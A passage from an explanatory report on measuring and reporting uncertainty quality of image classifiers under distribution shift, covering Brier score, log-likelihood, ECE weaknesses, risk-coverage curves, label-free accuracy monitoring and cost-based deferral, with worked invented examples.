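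It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from lowering confidence specifically on cloudy images. A layer that lowers confidence on every image would also reduce overconfidence under cloud and worsen calibration on clean images. To separate the two effects, one could raise the ordinary layer's temperature until its clean ECE was also 0.108, then compare both layers under cloud. Lehmann and colleagues did not report this comparison.

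## Measuring uncertainty quality

A smaller calibration gap under shift can mean that a model's confidence better separates correct predictions from incorrect ones, or only that its confidence is lower on every input. The gap and ECE cannot distinguish these cases, so researchers also use scores that depend on how confidence varies between predictions.

Two hypothetical two-class models are each right on 60 per cent of a set of shifted images. Model A reports a confidence of 0.88 on every image and model B reports 0.63, so their calibration gaps are 0.28 and 0.03. Neither model's confidence helps identify which predictions are wrong, because it is the same for every image.

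A and B could be the same network. A temperature of 3.74 lowers A's confidence from 0.88 to 0.63 without changing any predicted class. This removes almost all the overconfidence but leaves the errors just as hard to find.

### The Brier score

In its simplest form, the Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - o_i)^2,$$

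where $c_i$ is the confidence of prediction *i*, and $o_i$ is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. Model A scores 0.6 × 0.12² + 0.4 × 0.88² = 0.318, and model B scores 0.6 × 0.37² + 0.4 × 0.63² = 0.241.

Many studies apply the Brier score formula to the probabilities of all classes. Ovadia and colleagues then divide by the number of classes. With two classes, this gives the same values as above, and omitting the division would double them. Brier scores from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same version of the formula.

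The score has a well-known split into three parts, which *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) credits to a 1973 paper by Murphy. Suppose a share $w_k$ of the predictions has confidence $p_k$ and accuracy $q_k$, and overall accuracy is *a*. Then

$$\mathrm{BS} = \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (q_k - a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (p_k - q_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}.$$

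*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the reliability and resolution terms from the average squared error. In group $k$, this error is $q_k(1-p_k)^2 + (1-q_k)p_k^2$, which simplifies to $(p_k - q_k)^2 + q_k(1-q_k)$. The average of $(p_k - q_k)^2$ over the groups is the reliability term. The average of $q_k(1-q_k)$ is $a(1-a)$ minus the resolution, which is the variance of accuracy between groups.

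Reliability measures miscalibration, so despite its name, a low value is good. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between predictions with different confidences. For the two models, the split is:

| Model | Uncertainty | Resolution | Reliability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.240 | 0 | 0.078 | 0.318 |
| B | 0.240 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.241 |

B's whole advantage comes from reliability. Both models have a resolution of zero because each puts all its predictions in one group.

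A third model, C, has the same accuracy and mean confidence as A but is more confident on images where it is more often right. Its confidence is 0.95 on half of the images, where it is right 70 per cent of the time, and 0.81 on the other half, where it is right 50 per cent of the time. Its resolution is 0.010, its reliability 0.079 and its Brier score 0.309, still far worse than B's. If engineers had labels from the new conditions and corrected C's two confidences to 0.70 and 0.50, its score would be 0.230, compared with 0.240 for the best possible correction of A or B.

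In this form, the uncertainty term depends on the classifier's own accuracy and shrinks as accuracy falls below one half. A ten-class model that is right 10 per cent of the time and reports a confidence of 0.10 scores 0.09, much better than any of the models above. The version that covers all class probabilities is therefore safer when there are more than two classes, but accuracy should still be reported beside it.

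### Calibrated but useless

Suppose 60 per cent of the shifted images show ill patients. A program that outputs "ill" with a confidence of 0.60 for every image is right 60 per cent of the time. Its calibration gap and ECE are zero, and its Brier score of 0.240 is better than those of A and B. Ovadia and colleagues use this kind of prediction, which repeats the class frequencies, to show why ECE is not a proper scoring rule. A proper score also depends on resolution, so a well-calibrated model that can separate ill patients from healthy ones scores better than a program that repeats the class frequencies.

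*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* derives a simple test from this. A useful forecast has a Brier score below its uncertainty term, which means its resolution is larger than its reliability term. B is close to calibrated but fails this test.

### Negative log-likelihood

The negative log-likelihood is the cross-entropy loss used in training, calculated on test data. It is the average of $-\log p(y_i \mid x_i)$ over the test images.

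With two classes, a correct prediction has a loss of −log *c* and a wrong one has a loss of −log(1 − *c*). Model A's average loss is 0.6 × 0.128 + 0.4 × 2.120 = 0.925, and model B's is 0.6 × 0.462 + 0.4 × 0.994 = 0.675.

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended the split into uncertainty, resolution and reliability to every strictly proper score and any finite number of classes. For the log-likelihood, the uncertainty term is an entropy, which is 0.673 for both models. The reliability term, which measures miscalibration, adds 0.252 for A and 0.002 for B.

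The two scores differ most on confident errors. A wrong prediction with a confidence of 0.999999 adds 13.8 to the sum of log losses but at most 1 to the sum of squared errors, so a few mislabelled test images can dominate the log-likelihood. Ovadia and colleagues list this emphasis on extreme probabilities as a drawback. The Brier score's weakness is that it hardly responds to changes in the probabilities of rare events. If a patient has a rare disease and the model raises the probability of that disease from 0.001 to 0.01, the log loss falls by 2.3, but the squared error falls only from 0.998 to 0.980.

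Either score can differ between methods with similar accuracy. When Ovadia and colleagues tested methods on rotated and shifted handwritten digits, the accuracy curves were hard to tell apart, but the Brier scores differed clearly.

### Weaknesses of ECE

ECE depends on how the researcher groups predictions into bins. Suppose half of a model's predictions have a confidence of 0.72 and an accuracy of 0.62, and the other half have a confidence of 0.78 and an accuracy of 0.88. With ten bins of equal width, all the predictions fall in the bin from 0.7 to 0.8, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, and ECE is zero. With 15 bins, a boundary at 0.733 separates the two halves, and ECE is 0.10.

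ECE also depends on the number of test images. Accuracy in each bin differs from its long-run value by chance, and ECE counts these differences as miscalibration whether they are positive or negative. Even a perfectly calibrated model therefore has a positive ECE. With 15 equally filled bins and an accuracy near 0.8 in each, chance alone produces an ECE of about 0.07 on 300 images, 0.02 on 3,000 and 0.007 on 30,000. A well-calibrated model tested on a small hospital test set can therefore have a higher ECE than a miscalibrated model tested on a large photo collection.

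*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that this bias is largest for perfectly calibrated models and warns that it can lead engineers to choose the wrong recalibration method. Bins with equal numbers of predictions gave more accurate estimates than the equal-width bins used in most of the studies described so far. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) offers an estimator of the squared calibration error that corrects for the bias. *V-ECE* (2026) instead uses one part of the data to learn how accuracy depends on confidence and another to measure the error.

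No estimator solves the problem completely. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), estimating the squared version consistently requires some assumption about the model or the data. Part of the difficulty is that a tiny change in confidence can cause a large change in ECE, as *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) points out. The program that always reports 0.60 has an ECE of zero. If it instead reported 0.601 whenever it was right and 0.599 whenever it was wrong, the exact ECE, calculated separately for each confidence value, would be 0.48.

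None of this affects the comparison of A and B, since each classifier's predictions all fall in a single bin. The signed gap is easier to compare between studies because it needs no bins, although overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out in it.

### The risk-coverage curve

Deferral depends on the order of the confidences, and so does the risk-coverage curve. If *r*(*c*) is the error rate at coverage *c*, the share of predictions kept, the area under the curve is

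$$\mathrm{AURC} = \int_0^1 r(c)\,dc,$$

and lower is better. If confidence put every correct prediction before every wrong one, the area would be $(1-a) + a\ln a$, which is 0.094 at an accuracy of 0.60. Models A and B can only defer at random, so their error rate is 0.40 at every coverage, and so is the area.

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Calibration gap | +0.28 | +0.03 | +0.28 |
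| Brier score | 0.318 | 0.241 | 0.309 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.925 | 0.675 | 0.935 |
| AUROC for error detection | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Area under the risk-coverage curve | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Accuracy after deferring half | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

C has the worst log-likelihood of the three models, but it is the only one whose confidence helps find errors. A developer who looked only at calibration or only at a proper score would choose B, but C is the better choice if the system refers half of its cases to a doctor.

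*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) describes a flaw that the area under the curve also has. Because *r*(*c*) divides the errors by the number of predictions kept, an error near the top of the confidence ranking has a disproportionate effect on the area. With one error in ten predictions, the average error rate over the ten possible coverages is 0.293 if the error has the highest confidence and 0.193 if it has the second-highest. Moving the error from ninth place to tenth lowers the average only from 0.021 to 0.010.

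Traub and colleagues propose dividing by all predictions instead, so that each place counts equally. The resulting area is the average share of cases in which the system accepts a wrong prediction, and it follows from accuracy and the AUROC for error detection:

$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = (1-\mathrm{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2.$$

It is 0.20 for A and B and 0.175 for C. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, the older area was better for a method with lower accuracy and a worse ranking of errors. This was caused by a handful of confident errors among 446, on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. However, if a system will keep only its few most confident predictions, only errors at the top of the ranking matter, and the error rate at the planned coverage is more informative than either area.

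### Why rescaling does not repair a ranking

Any correction that preserves the order of the confidences leaves the risk-coverage curve unchanged. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) make this point about common recalibration methods in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, and add that replacing confidences with bin averages can make the curve worse. This gives many predictions the same value, so the system has to choose between them at random.

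Temperature scaling is a partial exception because it can change how images rank by confidence when there are more than two classes. Suppose there are three classes, and one image's top logit is 1 above the second and 10 above the third, while another image's top logit is 1.8 above both of the others. Their confidences are 0.731 and 0.752, but a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.620 and 0.552, which reverses their order. Rabanser and Papernot consider the possible benefit of such reordering small. In their experiments on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced ECE but left the distance from an ideal ranking almost unchanged. Ensembles of five networks improved the ranking most.

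They also tested whether the networks contained unused information about their errors by training a small extra network to predict from the last-layer features whether each answer was wrong. On CIFAR-10, it did barely better than the classifier's own confidence. On CIFAR-100 and a set of car photographs, it did clearly better, except with ensembles. Where it does better, the features can be used to rank answers by their likelihood of error more accurately than the softmax output does.

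On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the ranking of predictions by confidence moved further from the ideal as the corruption became more severe. A correction fitted on clean data cannot restore a ranking that the shift has disturbed.

### Testing shift detection and error detection together

Researchers usually evaluate shift detection, error detection and calibration in separate experiments, but a deployed system receives familiar images, corrupted ones and unknown objects in a single stream. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth et al., 2022) argues that this separation has hidden how well the methods work. It identifies four research fields that all aim to prevent silent failures, but each uses its own tests and baselines.

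One of their objections concerns the AUROC for error detection. Some methods change the classifier, which also changes the set of errors to detect. Suppose a classifier makes 10 errors in 100 predictions and its AUROC is 0.80. A new training method adds 10 more errors, all with lower confidence than any correct prediction. The AUROC rises to about 0.90, even though the classifier now makes twice as many errors.

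They object to shift detection because it rewards a method for flagging unusual images even if the classifier labels them correctly. For a classifier of apes and bears, it is unclear whether an ape of an unfamiliar species should count as an outlier. But the classifier's label for that ape is either right or wrong, and that is what matters for safety.

Jaeger and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating every method by the area under the risk-coverage curve, over a wide range of shifts. Their benchmark includes tissue images, wildlife photographs, unseen subtypes, 15 types of corruption at five levels, and new classes. For new classes, they leave out errors on familiar images so that the result reflects the unfamiliar ones. When they compared scores from all four fields, the largest softmax probability performed best overall. This reflects poorly on the newer methods, but it does not show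 that softmax confidence is good in absolute terms.

Their proposal combines error detection and shift detection but leaves out calibration, which they treat as a related goal with separate uses. This is reasonable for a system that defers a fixed share of its cases, because A and B then perform identically. But many systems defer cases below a fixed confidence threshold. At a threshold of 0.80, A would accept every image and B would defer every image, so for these systems the confidence values matter as well as the ranking they produce.

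### What later studies found

A study of medical images from the same year, *Failure detection in medical image classification* by Bernhardt, Ribeiro and Glocker, agrees with the main result. It tested several confidence scores on familiar data, and none consistently beat the softmax baseline at detecting errors. It also found that methods that improved shift detection did not necessarily improve error detection. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* reports a later medical benchmark under distribution shift in which no single score was best in all settings.

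The ranking of methods depends partly on the summary measure. When Traub and colleagues used their modified area to rerun the benchmark of Jaeger and colleagues, the top three of 13 methods changed on five of six datasets. They randomly resampled each test set 500 times and checked that chance did not explain the changes.

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, question whether one score should be used to detect both shifted inputs and misclassifications. In their approach, a system accepts a prediction only if a shift-detection score and a confidence score both pass their thresholds. They show why a joint test is needed by comparing two networks trained on CIFAR-100. The network trained on images with pasted-in patches was better at detecting handwritten digits as unfamiliar, but worse at ranking its errors on ordinary test images. Separate tests didn't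 show which network was better overall, while the joint measures favoured the one trained without patches.

Using two scores helped considerably when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training data, but only slightly when they were similar. Some improvement is built into the measure, because it picks the best pair of thresholds on the test data, and one threshold can always be set so low that it has no effect. The small gain on similar images is therefore more informative. It also fits the evidence on feature overlap, which affects both scores.

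Softmax confidence now looks easier to beat under shift. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, note that confidence barely responds to small changes in the parts of the features that don't affect how the logits relate to one another. Their method adds a measure of how typical those parts are for the predicted class. With all settings chosen on unshifted data, it matched or improved the excess area under the risk-coverage curve in 382 of 385 combinations of network and shift. The gains were larger where confidence had ranked errors poorly. Because the count includes ties, it is stronger evidence that the method rarely does harm than that it brings a large benefit everywhere.

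### A usable report

A short table can report these measures together. It needs one row for clean data and one for each severity, with columns for accuracy, mean confidence, the calibration gap, a proper score and accuracy after deferral. The example below uses invented figures for a two-class model, with 1,000 test images per row. The system defers the 20% of images with the lowest confidence, and the values after "±" are standard errors.

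| Condition | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap | Brier score | Accuracy after deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.916 ± 0.009 | 0.916 | 0.000 ± 0.008 | 0.065 ± 0.006 | 0.970 ± 0.006 |
| Severity 3 | 0.724 ± 0.014 | 0.874 | +0.150 ± 0.014 | 0.210 ± 0.010 | 0.780 ± 0.015 |
| Severity 5 | 0.600 ± 0.015 | 0.840 | +0.240 ± 0.016 | 0.302 ± 0.011 | 0.620 ± 0.017 |

Mean confidence falls here, but more slowly than accuracy. The gain from deferral shrinks from 5.6 points at severity 3 to 2 points at severity 5 (last column). An average over all severities would hide both patterns.

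The standard error of the gap is easy to calculate. The gap is the average of confidence minus outcome, and the simple Brier score is the average square of the same difference, so for *n* independent images

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{BS} - \mathrm{gap}^2}{n}}.$$

For model B with 1,000 images, this gives a standard error of 0.015, so its gap of 0.03 is only about two standard errors from zero. With 100 images it would be 0.049, and B would be statistically indistinguishable from a calibrated model, though A's gap of 0.28 would still be clearly different from zero.

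If the rows contain corrupted copies of the same photographs, their errors are not independent, and comparisons between rows should be made by resampling photographs with all their copies kept together. The resulting standard errors still leave out differences between training runs, and measuring those requires training several networks. A report that includes ECE should state the number and type of bins, and one that includes a proper score should state which version it uses.

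Separate rows also matter for choosing a model. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026) tested measures, including ECE, that researchers use to predict how much accuracy a network will lose on new data. Measures that ranked networks well for clean images did not reliably do so for corrupted ones.

### Monitoring without labels

Once a classifier is in use, correct labels often arrive late or never. Engineers can still record the distribution of confidence, the share of deferred cases, how often each class is predicted, how far the features are from the training data, and how much several models disagree. These quantities show that something has changed, but they don't directly show whether the predictions have become worse.

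The simplest estimate of accuracy without labels is mean confidence. It is correct if the model is calibrated on current data, but a shift puts that calibration in doubt. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), a study of classifiers that check content for safety, states that calibration is an assumption between recalibrations with fresh labels. Mean confidence would give an accuracy of 0.88 for model A and 0.63 for model B, when the actual accuracy of both is 0.60.

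Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, improve on this with a confidence threshold. Using labelled data from the old conditions, they set the threshold so that the share of images above it equals the classifier's accuracy. If accuracy is 92 per cent, then 92 per cent of those images lie above the threshold, and if only 75 per cent of the new images do, the estimated accuracy on the new images is 75 per cent. Across many image shifts, including corruptions and unseen subtypes, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

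The method still fails if confidence does not change with the shift. Garg and colleagues prove that no method can work in general, because identifying accuracy without labels is as hard as finding the best possible classifier. For example, if the two classes of an unlabelled dataset swapped names, every input and confidence would stay the same, but a model's accuracy could drop from 60 per cent to 40.

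Every method of this kind therefore assumes something about the shift, commonly that it is covariate shift, as *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes. *Suitability Filter* (2025) tests only whether accuracy has fallen below its level on a labelled test set, rather than producing a full estimate. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) relies on disagreement between models, which gives no warning when they all make the same mistake.

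Whichever of these methods is used, a steady mean confidence does not show that a model is safe to rely on. Suppose model A also reported 0.88 on clean images and was right 88 per cent of the time there. It would have been perfectly calibrated on those images, and its mean confidence would have stayed flat while its accuracy fell by 28 points. Three of the satellite encoders seem to have behaved similarly under the heaviest cloud. Mean confidence can also stay level because confidence rises on some inputs and falls on others.

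A few labels from the new conditions are more useful than a long record of confidence. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) uses both, following a gradual shift through successive batches of unlabelled data and requesting labels for selected cases. Even if the cases were chosen at random, 50 labels would be enough to reveal model A's fall of 28 points.

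## The case for reporting uncertainty quality in safety-critical systems

A few new labels can show that a classifier has become unreliable, but it may already have missed a tumour or an obstacle by the time they arrive. Many safety-critical systems therefore try to catch individual doubtful predictions before anyone acts on them. Lehmann and colleagues argue that accuracy on clean data does not show whether a model is fit for this use. They want developers to report a calibration measure or a proper score beside accuracy, and to test under more than one kind of stress.

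### The argument in four steps

The argument begins with the claim that developers cannot remove every error. Some inputs, such as a satellite image that shows only cloud, do not contain the answer. Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on photographs that annotators had labelled differently. The more the annotators disagreed, the less accurate a classifier was at any given level of deferral. Other errors are avoidable in principle but not in practice, because no training set covers every scanner, species and kind of weather that a system will encounter.

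If errors remain, safety depends on catching them or making them harmless. A delivery robot that moves at walking pace and stops on contact can safely misjudge some obstacles. A program that decides which patients need urgent care has no such protection, so it needs a way to identify which answers someone should check.

A system can use the classifier's confidence to choose which cases a person should review. This needs no extra computation, but it works only if confidence falls when the classifier becomes less reliable. That requirement applies only to systems that use confidence. Poor calibration does no harm if a doctor examines every image and never sees the program's confidence, but it matters if confidence determines which images the doctor sees.

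Accuracy does not show whether a classifier's confidence remains reliable under distribution shift. Two classifiers can be equally accurate on both clean and shifted images, yet only one may lower its confidence under the shift. Among the encoders that Lehmann and colleagues tested, accuracy on clean images was a weak predictor of calibration under cloud.

### What a confident error costs

Suppose an error costs 20 units and handing a case to a doctor costs 1. If a prediction has a probability *p* of being right, accepting it has an expected cost of 20(1 − *p*). Deferring is cheaper whenever this exceeds 1, which happens below *p* = 0.95. In general, the threshold is

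$$t = 1 - \frac{C_{\text{defer}}}{C_{\text{error}}}.$$

The system has no access to *p*, so it must use its confidence instead. Suppose it receives 1,000 shifted cases, reports a confidence of 0.97 on each and is right 70 per cent of the time. It accepts them all. If its confidence were accurate, the expected loss would be 1,000 × 0.03 × 20 = 600. The true figure is 1,000 × 0.30 × 20 = 6,000, whereas deferring every case would have given a loss of 1,000.

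The table compares this classifier with two others. All three are right on 70 per cent of the shifted cases.

| Confidence on the 1,000 cases | Cases accepted | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 on all | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| 0.70 on all | 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.98 on half, 0.42 on half, both justified | 500 | 700 |

The second classifier is calibrated, which is enough to avoid the loss. The third can also tell easy cases from hard ones, so it saves the doctor half the work. A classifier with 70 per cent accuracy could have any of the three costs.

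The order of the cases matters more when doctors have little time. If they can take only 200 of the 1,000 cases, the second classifier gives them no basis for choosing which 200, and the expected cost is 5,000. With the third classifier, the expected cost is 3,880 because all 200 come from the half where errors are common.

Overall accuracy can also hide the problem. Suppose 1 per cent of 100,000 cases are shifted and the first classifier is right on 97 per cent of the others. Its overall accuracy is 96.7 per cent, almost the same as 97, even though the shifted cases cost ten times as much, on average, as the familiar ones.

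The rule needs adjustment in practice because doctors also make mistakes. If they are wrong on 4 per cent of deferred cases, the expected cost of a deferral rises to 1.8 and the threshold drops to 0.91. If the shift confuses the doctors too and they are wrong on 20 per cent, deferring all 1,000 cases costs 5,000, only slightly less than accepting them.

Some errors are also worse than others. Suppose missing a disease has a loss of 20 and a false alarm has a loss of 2. At a confidence of 0.94, a diagnosis of "well" has an expected loss of 1.2, while a diagnosis of "ill" has an expected loss of 0.12. If the loss from deferring a case lies between these values, the system should defer the first diagnosis and accept the second. A single confidence threshold would treat both the same way, so the system needs a reliable probability for each class.

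### How far deferral falls short of the ideal

Rabanser and Papernot study how much accuracy a system loses because it defers the wrong cases. Let *a* be its accuracy on all cases and *c* its coverage, the share of cases it keeps. An ideal system would defer errors first, so its accuracy on the cases it keeps would be

$$\bar{A}(c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a, \\ a/c & \text{if } c > a. \end{cases}$$

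The shortfall is the difference between this ideal and the accuracy the system achieves at the same coverage. Its average over all coverages equals the excess area under the risk-coverage curve. Rabanser and Papernot trace the shortfall to five sources and suggest remedies.

| Source of the shortfall | Example | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain labels | Annotators disagree about an image | Repeated labels, training that tolerates wrong labels |
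| Limited model | A small network misses a visible pattern | A larger network, or one that learns from a stronger network |
| Poor ranking | Errors have higher confidence than correct answers | Ensembles, or scores that use the network's features |
| Small samples | The threshold comes from a few hundred images | More validation data |
| Imperfect training and distribution shift | The images come from another hospital | Adapting the model to the new data, reweighting |

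Repeated labels can correct annotators' mistakes but cannot supply information missing from an image. The uncertainty due to small samples shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of test cases, so halving it takes four times as many cases.

The sum of the five parts is an upper limit on the shortfall, and it can count the same error twice. Suppose every image has a clear label, and a classifier is right on 80 per cent of the images but defers on 20 per cent chosen at random. Its shortfall is 0.20, because ideal deferral would have removed every error. Poor ranking accounts for 0.20, and the limited model also accounts for 0.20 if it is measured according to the researchers' verbal description. The researchers acknowledge that the parts interact. A developer can therefore use the list to look for causes, but not to calculate how much each remedy would help.

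The theory gives an upper limit on the part of the shortfall due to shift, which depends on how much the old and new data differ. This difference is the largest gap, across a set of functions, between a function's average on the old data and its average on the new. A large difference allows a large shortfall but does not guarantee one, so the evidence that shift worsens deferral has to come from experiments.

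Rabanser and Papernot ran three tests of distribution shift. They stretched, rotated and moved a simple two-dimensional dataset of interlocking crescents, corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs at several severities, and tested a cancer classifier on tissue images from a different hospital. Accuracy fell further below the ideal as the shift grew. They conclude that developers who use deferral must combine it with a ranking that withstands shift or with a way to detect the shift.

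As with the excess area in the satellite study, a growing shortfall may reflect lower accuracy rather than a worse ranking. The invented report in the previous section shows how to check this. Its model deferred 20 per cent of cases, so the ideal accuracy and the effect of random deferral can both be calculated from its overall accuracy.

| Condition | Ideal accuracy after deferral | Achieved | Shortfall | Shortfall with random deferral |
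|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.000 | 0.970 | 0.030 | 0.084 |
| Severity 3 | 0.905 | 0.780 | 0.125 | 0.181 |
| Severity 5 | 0.750 | 0.620 | 0.130 | 0.150 |

The shortfall hardly changes from severity 3 to severity 5, but as a share of the shortfall under random deferral it rises from 69 to 87 per cent. The ranking has therefore become much less useful, and reporting the shortfall alone would not show this.

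### Using a separate shift detector

Some engineers would rather leave a classifier's confidence unchanged and add a program that recognises unfamiliar inputs, and there is good evidence for this approach. In the medical images with rulers and annotations, feature distance detected the artefacts much better than confidence did. Lehmann and colleagues also think signals from a network's features are more promising than its confidence for deciding when to abstain. They cite two systems built for satellite images. TARDIS detects shifted images from a network's internal activations and has been tested on 17 combinations of data and shift. SHRUG-FM maps burn scars, floods and landslides, and combines signs of unfamiliar geography and features with uncertainty in the prediction.

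In the satellite study, some of the confident errors came from images whose features had shifted a long way, so a method that monitors features might catch them. However, the study measured the shift by comparing each corrupted image with its clean original, which wouldn't be available for a satellite in use.

How much a detector helps depends on how many shifted cases it finds. Suppose there are 9,000 familiar cases and 1,000 shifted ones, with the same costs as before. The classifier reports a confidence of 0.97 for every case, but is right on 97 per cent of the familiar cases and 70 per cent of the shifted ones. The system defers every case that the detector flags, including 5 per cent of the familiar ones.

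| Safeguard | Expected cost of all 10,000 cases |
|---|---|
| No detector | 11,400 |
| Detector that finds 15 per cent of shifted cases | 10,830 |
| Detector that finds 80 per cent of shifted cases | 7,580 |
| Calibrated confidence of 0.70 on shifted cases, no detector | 6,400 |

The weaker detector in the table is about as good as softmax confidence was at finding unseen subtypes in the ImageNet-based sets, and it reduces the cost by only 5 per cent. The stronger detector reduces the cost by a third, but the 200 shifted cases it misses still have a confidence of 0.97.

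A detector also cannot show whether a shift does any harm. If the 1,000 unusual images were only a little brighter and the classifier still classified 97 per cent of them correctly, deferring 800 of them would be worse than accepting them.

For these reasons, a detector works best alongside reliable confidence. Users would still need a report of how many shifted cases it finds and how many familiar ones it flags by mistake, and these figures are themselves a measure of uncertainty quality.

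### Putting the effort into accuracy

Another objection is that developers should spend their time on accuracy, because a more accurate classifier would need less checking. The cost example partly supports this. If the overconfident classifier were right on 99 per cent of the 1,000 shifted cases instead of 70 per cent, accepting them all would cost 200, and its poor calibration would hardly matter.

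The improvement in accuracy has to be large, though. At 90 per cent accuracy, the overconfident classifier would still cost 2,000, twice as much as deferring everything. It breaks even only at 95 per cent, which is also the deferral threshold. Few of the shifted conditions in this report leave accuracy that high.

Improving a model's accuracy can also improve its uncertainty estimates. Rabanser and Papernot compared a small convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and a larger residual network on CIFAR-100 and on car photographs, and found that the more capable networks came closer to ideal deferral. Training on more subtypes per class likewise reduced overconfidence mainly by raising accuracy. In such cases, a developer choosing between a more accurate model and a better-calibrated one might reasonably choose the more accurate one.

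Reporting uncertainty quality beside accuracy adds little work. Anyone who measures accuracy under shift has already collected the images, labels and predictions, and the same run of the model produces the confidences. Calculating mean confidence, the Brier score and accuracy after deferral takes a few more lines of code. The hardest part is obtaining realistic shifted data with labels, which developers also need to measure accuracy.

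### What developers report

Lehmann and colleagues searched 152 papers that present general-purpose models for satellite and aerial images, and found that none reported ECE, the Brier score or a diagram of accuracy against confidence. In these papers, "calibration" referred to adjusting sensors, and "temperature scaling" almost always referred to a constant in the training loss. The closest any paper came was a remark, without figures, that one model's higher entropy made its predictions better calibrated.

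Neither of the two benchmark suites the researchers examined, GEO-Bench and PANGAEA, includes calibration. Two other benchmarks, REOBench and EarthShift, measure robustness to dozens of changed conditions but report only accuracy. A developer who follows common practice would therefore not see whether a classifier's confidence stays reliable as conditions change.

The audit covers what papers report, and some developers may have measured calibration without publishing it. It also provides little evidence about other fields. Lehmann and colleagues describe calibration measures as standard in medical image analysis and in work on language models.

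More calibration figures would help only if developers measured them the same way. An earlier audit of the same 152 papers found 46 cases where published accuracies for the same model on the same benchmark differed by more than ten points. Calibration figures would probably vary at least as much, since they also depend on the choice of bins, the size of the test set and any recalibration.

By contrast, the firm Artificial Analysis tests language models' factual knowledge, lets them decline to answer, and reports wrong guesses separately from accuracy. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong guesses divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly.

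Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. Of the remaining 40, one answers 24 wrongly and declines 16, while the other answers 2 wrongly and declines 38. Their accuracy is the same, but their hallucination rates, the share of those 40 questions answered wrongly, are 60 and 5 per cent. The test does not compare familiar with shifted questions, so it shows only that testers can routinely report how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining.

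Published uncertainty figures could also expose deliberate misuse. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) shows that someone who controls a model can manipulate its uncertainty to hide errors or deny people a service while its accuracy stays high. For example, a lender could train a model to report low confidence on applicants from one district, then use the low confidence as a reason to turn them away. If the model were right on 90 per cent of these applicants but reported a confidence of 0.55, a calibration check on that group would reveal a gap of −35 points. Rabanser proposes combining such checks with cryptographic proof that the lender uses the model that passed them.

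### Artificial corruptions and real conditions

Results from simulated fog may not hold in real fog. Lehmann and colleagues acknowledge that their corruptions only approximate real changes. They adjusted cloud opacity to each dataset and noise to each type of sensor, so severity 3 does not correspond to a single physical condition. Motion blur used the same settings throughout, but it smears a larger area of ground in images with coarser resolution. They did not test rotation or changes of scale.

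Some evidence suggests that the problem is not limited to one simulation. Overconfidence grew under cloud, noise and blur, which degrade an image in unrelated ways. It also grew in a different task, labelling every pixel of an image. On five datasets for this task, the strongest motion blur multiplied expected calibration error (ECE) by an average of 4.75 for the satellite encoders and 3.47 for encoders trained on photographs. The strongest noise multiplied it by 8.30 and 7.34, respectively.

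Tests on natural shifts, such as tissue images from another hospital and wildlife photographs from new locations, raise similar concerns. EarthShift tested eight satellite models on regions, sensors and periods absent from their training data, and found that their accuracy fell by roughly 15 to 20 per cent. It did not record confidence, so it cannot show whether the models became overconfident.

A test on artificial corruptions is more informative when a model fails it. If confidence stays at 0.75 while noise reduces accuracy to 8 per cent, engineers know that confidence can fail badly and should not rely on it without further evidence. If the model passes, they learn only how it handles the corruptions in the test. An encoder trained on ordinary photographs had the best calibration under moderate cloud but was average under blur, so a developer could make a model look better by choosing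 which corruption to test.

A report should therefore list the conditions the developer expects in use, explain the choice, and include those in which the model did badly. Where possible, the tests should use real images from another hospital, season or device. These tests would not cover unexpected conditions, which is a reason to keep collecting labels after the system goes into use.

### What people do with a confidence score

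Even well-calibrated confidence may not help if people ignore or misunderstand it. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tested this in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020). Participants used a model's predictions to help them judge whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Those who saw the model's confidence followed its predictions more often when confidence was high than when it was low, as they should. But their final decisions did not become significantly more accurate. A person can improve on a doubtful prediction only by knowing something the model does not.

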